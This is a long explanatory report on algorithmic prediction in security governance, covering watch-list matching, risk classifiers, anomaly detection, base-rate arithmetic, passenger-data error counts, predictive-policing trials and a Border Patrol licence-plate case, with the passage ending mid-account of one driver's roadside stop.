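# Algorithmic Prediction in Security Governance: Human Judgement, Sovereignty and Accountability

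## What does it mean to govern security by prediction?

Algorithmic prediction in security governance is the use of computed estimates to identify people, vehicles, payments and places as possible threats before anyone has proved wrongdoing. Police forces, border agencies, intelligence services and armed forces use it. A computer compares each case with a list, past cases or a description of what is normal, and produces a flag for each case it singles out. In human review, a person examines the flag before anyone acts on it. For example, an officer decides whether to question a traveller, stop a car or open a file.

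Security governance is the work that public bodies and the firms they hire do to find and act on threats through policing, border control, intelligence and armed force. Political scientists often use the term more widely. In *Security Governance*, Ceccorulli and Lucarelli (2014) start from a definition that covers almost any coordination among separate authorities, public or private, formal or informal, and they warn that such flexibility comes close to vagueness. They also found that one branch of the literature studies states and international organisations while another studies private security companies, with little contact between the two. That gap makes prediction harder to study, because a public agency may well run a company's software on data it bought from a third party.

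In security governance, a prediction is an estimate, computed from past data, of how likely a person, place or event is to prove a threat. Lazaro and Rizzi (2022) point out in *Predictive analytics and governance* that law also anticipates the future, by telling people in advance what will count as an offence, but without forecasting who will commit one. Much of what agencies call prediction concerns the present, such as whether a lorry is carrying drugs now, and researchers have coined the term "nowcasting" for such estimates.

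### Matching, predicting and detecting anomalies

Three quite different operations can produce a flag, and official documents and news reports often run them together.

The simplest method is matching, in which a computer checks whether a new record belongs to someone or something on a list of names, faces or number plates that an agency already holds. Secure Flight, the US programme that checks airline passengers against government watch lists, works this way. So does Mobile Fortify, a phone application that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records, which US immigration agents began using in May 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Whoever compiled the list has already judged, on whatever grounds, who or what is dangerous, so the computer only has to establish identity, but it can get that wrong. To illustrate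 how little checking data sellers do, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, cites a 2021 Supreme Court case about a credit reporting company that had labelled people as threats to national security because their first and last names matched a list (EPIC, 2025).

Analysts can predict behaviour without a list of names by fitting a statistical model to past cases whose outcomes they know, such as whether a person absconded or kept every appointment. The model relates the recorded features of each case to its outcome, then scores new cases. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used such a score, the "Hurricane Score", from February 2019. It ran from one to five, with higher numbers indicating a greater expected risk that a noncitizen living in the community while officials processed their case would abscond. *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises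 more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that ICE had retired the tool by July 2026.

Anomaly detection requires no prior definition of the threat. The system builds up a pattern of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. In computer security, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) contrasts signature-based detection, which compares network traffic with profiles of known attacks, with anomaly detection, which looks for irregular data and continually updates its own boundary between normal and abnormal. Aanonsen's case is EINSTEIN, a system the US government introduced in 2003 to detect intrusions into its agencies' networks. It moved from signature-based detection towards anomaly detection over three versions and apparently ended in 2024.

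A flag means something different when anomaly detection is applied to people rather than network traffic. Aradau and Blanke (2017), in *Governing others*, argue that the method singles out a person as a "dot" far from the other dots, a "spike" in activity over time or a "node" with odd connections in a network, rather than as an enemy or someone with the traits of a known risky type. Such a flag therefore gives the reviewer less to go on than a prediction does, because it marks the case as unusual without indicating whether anything is wrong. Aanonsen concludes that anomaly detection starts from no normative view of who is dangerous. This is true of the calculation but less true of the system around it, because somebody still chooses which behaviour to record and how unusual it must be to trigger a flag.

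American law distinguishes matching from prediction but groups prediction with anomaly detection. The Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007, now part of the U.S. Code, requires agencies to report every year on searches that look for "a predictive pattern or anomaly" indicative of terrorism or crime. It excludes "subject-based" searches, which start from a particular person, so agencies do not have to report matching. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, noted that an official report on data mining in 2006 had already left out Secure Flight. The Act also exempts programmes whose only purpose is to protect government computers, wording that would exclude a system like EINSTEIN.

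The same data can serve all three operations. A camera that reads number plates can check each plate against a list of stolen cars, and the stored sightings can later help train a model to flag journeys that look suspicious or merely unusual.

### From cybernetics to learned models

Security agencies used calculation long before they had machine learning. *Securing with algorithms* (Amoore and Raley, 2017) traces the practice to Cold War cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Mid-twentieth-century strategists combined cybernetics with statistics and behavioural analysis, hoping for procedures that would give a definite answer in a dangerous and uncertain world. Amoore and Raley see today's systems as an extension of that hope rather than a clean break. Civilian government had taken up related methods by the 1970s. In 1977, US officials ran Project Match,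 which compared welfare records with federal payrolls to find employees who were claiming benefits fraudulently. EPIC counts it among the earliest government uses of data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of records.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments turned their attention to events that were improbable but catastrophic. The official commission of inquiry blamed, among other things, a failure of imagination. Aanonsen, drawing on Amoore's earlier work, describes a shift in the burden of proof, in which those who wanted to wait for clearer evidence now had to justify waiting. "Connect the dots" became the slogan for combining records held by separate agencies.

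The data-mining tools available in 2001 came largely from commerce. Amoore and Raley explain that these algorithms searched past transactions for patterns, from which analysts could derive rules for detecting future events. An association rule, for example, records that customers who buy one product tend to buy another, and analysts could look for similar links among tickets, addresses and payments.

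Total Information Awareness, the most ambitious programme, was a Defense Department project to predict terrorism by combining every available government and commercial record on every person. Congress stopped it after the public learned of it in 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* lists several programmes that drew less attention but still concerned legislators in the following years, including the Automated Targeting System, which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses to screen travellers and cargo. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of both CBP and ICE, acknowledged in 2008 that this system and two others mined data, but added that none of them made "unevaluated automated decisions about individuals" (quoted in KDnuggets' *Department of Homeland Security data mining report to Congress*). The assurance that a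 person always reviews the results before the state acts is therefore almost as old as the systems.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed how the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ collected and analysed communications data in bulk. Aradau and Blanke cite one of the disclosed documents, a 2012 NSA paper titled "SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning". By then, the NSA was therefore trying out machine learning to find particular kinds of people.

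An analyst can read a written rule. If a rule flags every passenger who pays cash for a one-way ticket on the day of travel, an officer can see why it flagged a particular passenger and can think of innocent reasons. In a learned model, engineers supply data and a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the output fits. No one writes down the resulting rule. Amoore and Raley conclude from this change that algorithms now determine who comes to an analyst's attention, and that the analyst "cannot meaningfully access" the process. They make this theoretical claim in the introduction to a journal's special issue, and they tested no analysts. They also say that rules-based systems remain extraordinarily important in security work, so a flag today may still come from a rule that an analyst can read.

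### Where agencies use it

Traveller screening has the longest continuous record. DHS still classed the Automated Targeting System as data mining in the mid-2010s. Vehicle movement analysis relies on cameras that read number plates. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) recounts that CBP agents have used the network of the company Flock, which can follow cars across the whole United States, and ICE began operating its own plate-analysis tool in September 2025 before moving it back to a pilot.

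Police forecast crime by place and by person. They rank streets or districts by expected crime to help commanders decide where to send patrols, and they rank individuals by their estimated chance of committing an offence or falling victim to one. EPIC's *Closing the Data Mines* (2025) traces both aims, directing resources and identifying suspects, back through decades of police and intelligence work.

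Immigration enforcement now combines all the techniques. Besides Mobile Fortify, ICE uses ELITE, made by the data company Palantir. Froude describes ELITE as an app for mapping "potential deportation targets" in an area, while DHS describes its outputs as only cleaned-up address data. At the border, Anduril towers scan the landscape, estimate whether a moving object is a person and alert agents.

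Banks monitor payments for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing and report suspicious ones to the authorities. ICE has run a related system on trade data, one of three that DHS declared in 2008. The stakes are highest in military targeting. Amoore and Raley mention the "signature strike", in which a drone attacks people because their recorded behaviour fits a pattern, even if the attacker doesn't know who they are.

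DHS listed 238 uses of artificial intelligence in its 2025 inventory. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 86 of them as law enforcement, including 49 at CBP and 29 at ICE. These figures are a rough guide at best. Some of the 86 uses predict nothing (one is an autonomous underwater vehicle), and FedScoop's breakdown of the full list adds up to only 205 active uses. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) also covers only uses that are neither classified nor sensitive. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses at 56 federal agencies, but FedScoop notes that this omits the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community. The public count therefore largely excludes targeting and bulk interception, two of the most consequential uses.

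### Judgement, authority and accountability

Whether prediction replaces human judgement depends on what reviewers do with a flag. They may follow a system's output when the available evidence shows it to be wrong (automation bias) or reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion). An override, a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation, may reflect good judgement or aversion, and a long run of acceptances may reflect a good system or an inattentive reviewer. Counting overrides will not show which explanation is right unless someone also knows which flags were correct.

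Froude, a research analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, holds that independent review is a myth because nobody can unsee an output. That is an opinion about psychology, which only experiments can test. Her example of the border towers makes a different point that does not depend on psychology. Agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Review begins with the cases a system has flagged, so no one examines the cases it passed over, however careful the reviewer is.

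A second dispute concerns where prediction shifts authority. Sovereignty is supreme authority over a territory, and it includes both the power to decide on exceptions to the law and independence from outside control. Prediction could affect these separately. A score that leads officials to suspend someone's ordinary protections involves the power to decide on exceptions, while a border agency's dependence on a foreign company's software concerns independence. Authority can also move within a state, from the officer at the checkpoint to the office that sets the threshold score for flagging a case, while the state remains as sovereign as before. Amoore and Raley write of "new forms of political authority" and doubt that decisions ever rested with humans alone, but a claim this broad can't be checked until these different effects are separated.

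Governing by prediction also raises the question of who is accountable when a flag harms someone. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. Amoore and Raley regard a security decision as the work of a composite of people and algorithms, in which no single responsible observer stands out. That description may be accurate, but a court still has to summon somebody, and the candidates include the officer, the agency, the supplier and whoever chose the data.

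The body that questions a system must also know that it exists. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set. In February 2025, the department's own inspector general had similarly complained that DHS at first left 66 uses of AI, including ICE's facial recognition system, out of its mandatory reporting.

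## How does an algorithm flag someone, and how often is the flag wrong?

The public can learn from an inventory that an agency uses prediction, but an officer who has to act on a flag needs to know how far to trust it. That depends on how the computer produced the flag and how rare the threat is among the cases screened. When threats are very rare, most of a system's flags will be wrong even if it seldom misjudges a case.

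### Training a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into groups, such as lorries to search and lorries to wave through. Suppose a customs agency wants one that picks out lorries carrying drugs. Each past case's label is its recorded outcome, which here is whether officers found drugs when they searched the lorry. A lorry that nobody searched has no label, so the agency's engineers must either leave it out of the data or assume it was clean.

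The engineers next choose features, the recorded properties the computer will use to compare lorries. These might include the route, declared weight, hour of arrival and number of earlier crossings. If each feature is an axis, every lorry is a point in an abstract space, and lorries with similar records lie close together. Chicago police crime data can have 22 features for each reported incident, and several of them (street block, police beat, ward, latitude and longitude) describe its location in different ways.

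A training procedure then searches for a rule that separates the points labelled "drugs" from the rest. In one of the simplest models, the computer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training means adjusting the weights until past drug shipments score high and clean lorries score low. A decision tree splits the cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. A neural network combines many layers of weighted sums, so it can draw a much more irregular boundary between the two groups. CivicScape, a policing software company that made its methods public, used 100 neural networks to forecast violent crime in Chicago.

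The last step is to set a threshold. A score of 0.8 affects the driver only once somebody decides that officers will search every lorry scoring above, say, 0.7. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of finding drugs only if roughly 80 out of every 100 lorries with that score turn out to be carrying them, and engineers have to check this on cases they kept out of the training data.

Some agencies write their rules by hand, but they also base them on past cases. Under European Union law, airlines send their booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR), to a special unit in each member state. The unit's computers compare the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", or combinations of risk indicators. The European Commission (2020) gives examples in its review of the system: a ticket from a travel agency that police associate with traffickers, a route longer and more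 expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. Analysts develop and test these criteria on stored records of earlier journeys, and update them when offenders change their routes.

### Measuring the unusual

An anomaly detector needs no labels. It measures how far each new case is from the pattern of normal activity, or how rare such a case is, and flags the most extreme cases.

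Spotting an outlier is simple with a single measurement. If a phone usually makes about 20 calls a day, and on most days the number falls within five of that, a day with 60 calls is far outside the usual range. With many features, the computer has to combine different kinds of measurement, so somebody must decide whether an hour's difference in departure time counts for as much as a hundred kilometres' difference in distance. That decision can determine whether a traveller counts as an outlier.

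The "dots", "spikes" and "nodes" that Aradau and Blanke describe correspond to three such measurements. A traveller is a dot when hardly anyone else shares the same combination of route, luggage and method of payment. A bank account that normally receives ten transfers a month shows a spike if it receives 80 in a day, which a computer can detect from that account's history alone.

In network data, such as a map of which phones call one another, each phone is a node. GCHQ analysts had long used contact chaining, which starts from a suspect's phone and follows its calls outwards. Anomaly detection can begin without a suspect. One GCHQ research document from the Snowden disclosures discusses "closed loops", small groups of phones with few links to the rest of the network. A closed loop might be a terrorist cell, but it might also be a family with separate phones for calling one another, or a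 team of carers.

Many innocent people are unusual in some respect. A nurse who crosses a border to work nights may appear as an outlier, and a family collecting money for a funeral may cause a spike in payments. The more features an agency records, the more ways there are for a person to be unusual. Competent attackers try to look ordinary, so some of the people an agency most wants to find will not stand out in the data.

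The number of flags is also not a measure of the number of threats. If an agency flags the most unusual 0.1% of ten million journeys, it will flag 10,000 journeys whether the travellers include a hundred terrorists or none.

In a 2008 presentation on XKeyscore, a tool for searching internet data, the NSA suggested that analysts look for someone whose language was out of place in the region or who was using encryption. The first description fits most migrants and foreign correspondents. Encryption has since become a standard feature of messaging apps, so using it is no longer anomalous.

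NSA slides on SKYNET, an experiment in finding couriers by machine learning, presented Ahmad Zaidan as a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. He was its Islamabad bureau chief, and he denies any association with al-Qaeda. The programme used data on who travelled together, shared contacts, stayed overnight with friends and visited other countries. A reporter who covers militant groups may well do all of this.

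Scale makes the problem worse. After a 2009 attack at the Fort Hood army base in Texas, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, invited proposals for detecting anomalies in insiders' behaviour. It calculated that a year's data on the base's 65,000 personnel would form a network of about 15 million nodes and 4.7 billion links. DARPA wrote that no established technique could find anomalies in data of that size with an acceptable rate of false positives.

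### Why most flags are false when threats are rare

Three quantities determine how often a flag is right. The base rate, *b*, is the share of screened cases that are real threats. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of real threats that the system flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Suppose an agency screens *N* cases. It contains *N* × *b* real threats, and the system flags *N* × *b* × *d* of them. The remaining *N* × (1 − *b*) cases are harmless, and the system flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of those. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real threats, is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags. *N* cancels out, which leaves:

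precision = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose 100 of 10 million journeys involve a real target, a base rate of one in 100,000. A system that detects 90% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the other journeys will flag 90 targets and about 50,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless journeys. Of about 50,090 flags in all, about one in 557 will be right, a precision of 0.18%.

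People tend to find this result surprising because they confuse the chance that the system flags a target, which is 90%, with the chance that a flagged traveller is a target, which is less than 0.2%. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the digital rights campaign group epicenter.works, gives the example of a city of one million inhabitants, 100 of them terrorists. Surveillance with an error rate of 1% catches 99 of the terrorists and also flags 9,999 law-abiding people. Someone who hears that the system is 99% reliable may conclude that a flagged person is almost certainly a terrorist, when the probability is about 1%.

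For the same reason, accuracy is a poor measure of such a system. Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 9,999,900 of the 10 million journeys correctly, an accuracy of 99.999%, but would catch nobody. A buyer therefore learns little from a supplier's claim of high accuracy without also knowing the base rate and both error rates.

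To raise precision to 50% while still detecting 90% of the targets, the engineers would have to cut false alarms to about nine per million harmless journeys. Few measurements of human behaviour distinguish people that accurately. Raising the base rate is usually easier. If investigators had already narrowed the search to a group in which one person in 100 was a real target, the same 90% detection rate and 0.5% false alarm rate would give a precision of about 65%. The error rates might change, since innocent people in a group of suspects probably resemble the guilty more than the average traveller does. Even so, a flag from a tool that works tolerably on a list of suspects can be nearly useless as evidence against a member of the general public.

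### Choosing whom to burden

Officials can reduce false flags by raising the threshold, but they will also miss more targets. On the same 10 million journeys, for example, a stricter setting might detect 50% of the targets and raise false alarms on 0.01% of non-target journeys.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 0.01% |
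| True flags | 90 | 50 |
| False flags | about 50,000 | about 1,000 |
| Targets missed | 10 | 50 |
| Precision | 1 in 557 | 1 in 21 |

With the higher threshold, the agency flags about 49,000 fewer harmless travellers but misses 40 more targets. Lowering the threshold therefore adds about 1,225 false flags for each extra target caught. No calculation can settle whether that is worth it. That depends on how much harm a missed target would do, how likely officers are to prevent it once they have a flag, and what a false flag does to the person flagged. This many false flags may be acceptable if each one only leads a clerk to check a booking again, but it is much harder to defend if each leads to a strip search, and it would be indefensible if each led to a missile strike.

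Setting the threshold divides risk between possible victims of an attack and innocent people who come under suspicion, even if an engineer sets it as a technical parameter. Often the number of available staff determines the threshold instead. If checking a flag takes ten minutes, the lower threshold in the example creates more than 8,000 hours of work and the higher one about 175. Police forces in Germany and Switzerland that use crime forecasts have adjusted the number of alerts to avoid overloading their patrols. This is sensible management, but it means that whether a place counts as suspicious can depend on how many officers are on duty.

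False alarms also fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone who always pays cash, travels at short notice and takes an odd route home will match the same pattern every time, while most other passengers will never match it. Officers may therefore stop a small group of people again and again, even though the average false-alarm rate at the lower threshold is 0.5%. If errors were random, that rate would give someone who made 20 journeys a year about a 10% chance of at least one false flag.

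### Unreliable labels and feedback loops

Security agencies rarely know which cases are real threats, although the example so far has assumed that someone does. They have records of who was searched, arrested or convicted, and engineers use these as labels in place of the truth. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that how likely a crime is to come to the notice of police varies significantly with race, sex and age. A model trained on arrests learns to predict arrests, which depend partly on what people do and partly on where officers look.

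Police records capture some offences more fully than others. Victims usually report burglaries, and a burglary has a fixed address, which is one reason developers of predictive policing began with burglary and car crime. A drug sale has no victim to call the police, so it enters the records mostly when an officer chooses to stop someone. White-collar crime, which other bodies record separately, hardly appears on police crime maps.

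Bad labels also make tests of a system unreliable. If engineers measure success by whether arrests followed, a model that has learned where police make arrests will pass. The system's failures to flag people it should have flagged can stay hidden, because officers seldom search people it has not flagged.

When patrols follow the forecast, the bias can persist or grow. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, and officers record one offence for every shift they spend in either. Last year commanders sent 60 shifts to the north and 40 to the south, so the records show 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south. If the software divides this year's 100 shifts in proportion to those records, the new records will also show 60 and 40, and more years of data will not correct the imbalance. If commanders instead send 80 shifts to whichever district ranks higher, the new records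 will show 80 offences in the north and 20 in the south. The forecast that the north has more crime will then appear to have been right, even though both districts have the same amount of drug dealing.

This example leaves out factors that might break the loop, such as residents of the south reporting offences themselves or patrols deterring dealers in the north. Jorgensen and colleagues mention that analysts can locate lasting concentrations of violence by combining police data with hospital and ambulance records, which do not depend on patrols. An agency can also check a small random sample of unflagged cases. This yields labels that earlier flags have not influenced, and it is the most direct way to estimate how many targets the system misses. However, random checks raise their own question of fairness, because officers must check people they have no evidence against.

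### Error counts from passenger screening

The best-known official error count for security screening comes from the EU's passenger-data system. In 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing were incorrect matches. The Court of Justice of the European Union cited this figure, from the Commission's 2020 review, in its *Ligue des droits humains* judgment (2022).

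One in six and one in 557 aren't comparable because they measure different things. The EU's one in six combines hits against police databases with hits on the pre-determined criteria. Finding someone in a database is much easier than spotting an unknown terrorist, and the criteria alone may have performed better or worse than the combined figure. The EU count also treats a match as "incorrect" if a reviewer rejected it. The one in six passed that review, but it didn't establish that they had done anything wrong. The Court mentioned the possibility of false negatives without giving a number.

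The EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, cites a Commission figure that automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, close to the 0.5% in the worked example. At that rate, about 5,900 of every million passengers were flagged, and fewer than 1,000 of them would have remained flagged after review if the five-in-six ratio held.

The European Commission argued, as eucrim reports, that because only a small fraction of the data reached law enforcement, the system was identifying high-risk passengers without affecting honest ones. This inference is weak, because a small flagged share shows that the threshold is high, but not that the right people are above it. The Commission had better evidence in the cases that national authorities described to it, including some they said they could not have solved without passenger data. The cases included arrests of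 people previously unknown to the police. The EDPB objected that the case studies were few compared with the amount of data processed, and it doubted whether passenger data had been necessary in one of them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the errors limited the system's usefulness but did not make it unsuitable, provided that people properly checked the results.

Germany has published more recent counts. In 2022, airlines sent 424.3 million passenger records, according to a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament. Comparing them with police databases produced 441,608 "technical hits". Officials checked these manually and passed 87,845, or about 20%, to the border authorities. For 2024, a later Bundestag paper reports 548 million records on about 153 million passengers. These produced 207,409 technical hits, of which officials passed on about 90,000, or about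 43%.

The number of hits fell by more than half in two years, while the number confirmed on review hardly changed. This looks like a real reduction in false matches, perhaps from better data or stricter matching rules, and it is a useful corrective to the EU figure from 2018 and 2019. More than half of the hits were still wrong, and staff have to check them. Germany's passenger-data work had about 217 posts.

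The outcomes after review are less clear. *BKA*, a report by the German technology news site heise on figures from the Federal Criminal Police Office, lists 1,525 arrests in 2024. Border officers also carried out 3,908 open checks and 2,363 observations or covert checks, made 2,233 inquiries into a person's whereabouts and refused entry 397 times. These add up to 10,426 cases. There was one arrest for about every 100,000 passengers and every 136 technical hits. A further 67,059 cases arose from searches for objects rather than people, and nobody has evaluated their outcomes.

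An arrest under an existing warrant is a solid result, and a reader who knows only the EU's figure of five in six might underrate the system. But because the warrants predate the flights, the German figures show how well computers recognise people the police already want. They don't support the claim that travel patterns reveal unknown offenders. The system is still growing. The German government told the Bundestag that by the end of August 2025 the system had processed data on about 90% of that year's air passengers.

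### Quiet Skies and the trials of crime forecasting

The US Transportation Security Administration's Quiet Skies programme went further than matching names. It used rules based on travel history and other intelligence to choose passengers for undercover air marshals to watch during their journeys. The Department of Homeland Security ended the programme in June 2025 and said that it had not stopped a single terrorist attack. Attackers are so rare that even a good system could run for years without encountering one, so this is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. But the programme's supporters also had no successes to justify following innocent people.

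Crime forecasts are easier to test because burglaries and car thefts are common. Researchers can test whether a forecast identifies the right places and whether crime falls when patrols go there. A forecast may identify the right places even if sending patrols there doesn't reduce crime.

The most favourable result comes from a 2015 randomised trial in Los Angeles, where an algorithm predicted more of the crime that followed than the police department's own crime analysts did. The researchers also reported that crime fell when patrols used the algorithm's forecasts. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol, the company that sold the software, so independent replication matters more than usual.

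Jorgensen and colleagues accept that such tools may make forecasts more accurate, but they find no evidence that the tools prevent crime. They give PredPol as their example, although the two evaluations they cite, from 2014 and 2016, tested other systems in Shreveport, Louisiana, and in Chicago. Their conclusion is fair for those two cities, but it leaves out the crime reduction reported in Los Angeles.

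The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, backed both projects in 2011 and used the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to evaluate them, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Chicago's system ranked people rather than places, producing a "heat list" of about 400 residents whom the police considered most likely to be involved in violence. Steven Caluris, a police commander, said, "If you end up on that list, there's a reason you're there." RAND compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and found no sign that the programme had made those listed less likely to be shot.

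In Philadelphia, researchers randomly assigned police districts to different uses of a crime forecast. Some sent marked cars to the predicted areas, some sent unmarked cars, some only told officers about the forecast, and others carried on as before. Property crime appeared to fall where marked cars patrolled, but there were too few crimes in the predicted areas to rule out chance.

The numbers are small because the base rate falls as a forecast covers a smaller area and a shorter time. A forecast for a few streets during a single shift has a lower base rate than one for a neighbourhood over a month, although it sounds more useful. Jorgensen and colleagues question the value of "real-time" forecasts for this reason. Journalists at The Markup, a news site, compared PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes that police later recorded and found that hardly any matched.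 The low base rate helps to explain this result.

The Plainfield check undermines any suggestion that a forecast tells officers a crime is about to happen. It cannot show whether the software was worse than the alternatives, because an experienced officer asked to name a street, a shift and a type of crime would also have been wrong nearly every time. A fair comparison would test the same number of predictions from the officer, the software and a plain map of last year's crimes. The R Street Institute points out that hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols where crime has clustered in the past, has one of the strongest evidence bases in criminology. Buyers of forecasting software therefore need to know how much it improves on such a map, and the trials give little reason to expect a large gain.

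These trials tested software that is now about a decade old. Current models can use far more data and may well forecast better. But the same base rates apply to them, and if police train them on the same arrest records, they will learn from the same labels.

### What a flag is good for when most flags are wrong

A flag can be useful even when its precision is low. In the worked example, a randomly chosen journey has a one in 100,000 chance of involving a target, while a flagged journey has a one in 557 chance, about 180 times higher. To find 90 of the 100 targets by random checks, officers would have to examine nine million journeys instead of 50,000. If they had time for only about 1,000 checks, they would find 50 targets using the stricter threshold and most likely none by checking at random.

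An agency that cannot examine everyone will probably rely on officers' hunches if it has no algorithm. Hunches are sometimes wrong too, and hardly anyone records how often. An officer who stops young men of a certain appearance is also applying a classifier, but nobody has written down its features, and its threshold varies with the officer's mood and the time of day. An algorithm's scores leave a record that outsiders can test if the agency allows it. The Los Angeles trial suggests that an algorithm can rank places better than trained analysts can, though ranking individual people is a different task.

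This defence is strongest when the flag only sets the order in which officials look at cases and the next step is easy and private, such as checking a date of birth. It weakens as the next step becomes more intrusive. Even an excellent ranking can fail to justify detaining the person at the top, who is probably harmless when very few people in the population are threats.

Some people reject certain kinds of prediction whatever the error rate. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics in Britain to discuss 13 police uses of AI. All three groups that rated crime hotspot mapping considered it a medium risk, acceptable in some settings with rigorous checks. All four that rated risk assessment of individuals said police should not use it. They objected to judging people by what they might do, and a more precise model would not have resolved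 that objection. The organisers had recruited mostly through a programme against racial disparities in policing, so the participants do not represent the public or the police at large.

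## Who decides what between the data and the police stop?

The US Border Patrol, the branch of CBP that polices the land between official crossings, flags drivers based on their routes, and a flag can lead to deputies emptying someone's car at the roadside. Tau and Burke (2025) revealed the programme in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, written for the Associated Press (AP). They interviewed eight former officials, who spoke anonymously, and read thousands of pages of court and government documents. In their account, a person makes a decision at almost every step between the camera and the search.

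### Where to watch and what to look for

The first decision is where to put the cameras. CBP obtained authority for a domestic plate-reading programme in 2017 and said then that it might hide cameras along a smuggling route during an investigation and remove them afterwards. Some have become permanent. An AP photographer visited sites named in more than two dozen Arizona permit applications in October 2025 and found most of the hidden equipment still in place. The agency often hides it in orange and yellow roadworks barrels. One camera near Phoenix was more than 120 miles from Mexico, although the Border Patrol normally works within 100 miles of a land or sea border. State transport officials approve permits that comply with state and federal rules, but told AP that they do not know the details of how the agency uses the readers.

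Local governments also add cameras. Operation Stonegarden, a federal grant programme, pays police and sheriffs to buy plate readers, which the Border Patrol then connects to its network. It also pays deputies overtime to work on the Border Patrol's priorities. Through the company Flock alone, the agency for a time had access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states, though Flock says it has paused its pilot programmes with CBP. A town that buys cameras to find stolen cars may therefore help determine which roads federal agents can monitor, even if its council did not intend to.

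The Border Patrol wrote its own criteria for what counts as suspicious, and agents have stopped people for driving on back roads, using a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. A former CBP official told Tau and Burke that the agency began work on pattern recognition in Southern California about a decade ago. It learned to use plate records to establish "patterns of life" for vehicles and identify "abnormal" routes, including ones that seemed to avoid checkpoints. CBP also told Congress that the system compares plates with "hot lists", so the programme appears to combine matching with a search for unusual behaviour.

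The exact rule is secret. AP could not establish how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Maine writes that little is known about the criteria or the software.

### From a flag to a tip

The software sends unusual patterns to a person for inspection. Many Border Patrol sectors have intelligence units that analyse licence plate data, and an agent there can dismiss the flag, send a patrol or ask local police to stop the car. This is the programme's human review. Experiments on reviewers give some idea of how much independent judgement to expect from it.

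Agents pass on some of their tips by WhatsApp. AP obtained more than 70 pages of messages from June and July 2025 in a group called Northwest Highway, where Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies traded tips based on little more than a driver's quick trip to the border region and back. They could tell whether a car was a rental and whether its driver worked for a ride-hailing company. After stops, they shared people's home addresses and social media profiles. One participant had switched on automatic deletion, so the only record of why an agent suspected a driver may be a short message that has been deleted by the time a court asks for it.

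### The stop and search of Alek Schott

In March 2022 Alek Schott, who works for his father's pipeline equipment business, drove from the Houston area to Carrizo Springs in south Texas. He spent the night in a hotel about 80 miles from the border, attended an engine trial at a customer's site and set off home. Federal agents knew about the overnight trip, the hotel and his meeting there with a female colleague in the morning. Highway plate readers alone could hardly have shown them the meeting. Tau and Burke, who report these details, do not say whether the software or an agent first picked out the trip. Either way, the trip fitted one of the known criteria, a short visit to the border region.

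Deputies from the Bexar County Sheriff's Office pulled Schott over near San Antonio at the Border Patrol's request. The fullest account of what followed is the *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023), which the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, filed on Schott's behalf. It gives Schott's side, but it cites the deputies' body-camera footage almost minute by minute.

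Deputy Joel Babb had to find a lawful reason for the stop. He told Schott that Schott had been "drifting over that fog line pretty hard", referring to the line at the edge of the road. Schott's lawyers say footage from his own dashboard camera shows him keeping to his lane throughout. Babb later testified that under the Texas traffic code "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

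Babb then had several chances to end the encounter. He said almost at once that he would give only a warning, and his computer checks turned up no warrants and no criminal record. Schott explained the hotel, the customer and the engine. Babb kept asking questions and, after about ten minutes, asked to search the truck. When Schott refused, he called for a drug dog, which took about 20 minutes to arrive.

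Babb told the dog's handler, Deputy Martin Molina, that this was the truck he had been looking for and that "they've been tracking it". He also described Schott as "real nervous", although the lawyers say the footage shows him calm. The dog jumped up at the driver's door and barked. The lawyers say it did so just after Molina gestured upwards, and allege that he prompted it. Even if Molina did not prompt the dog, he had heard about the tip before it sniffed the truck, so the alert was a less independent check than it seemed.

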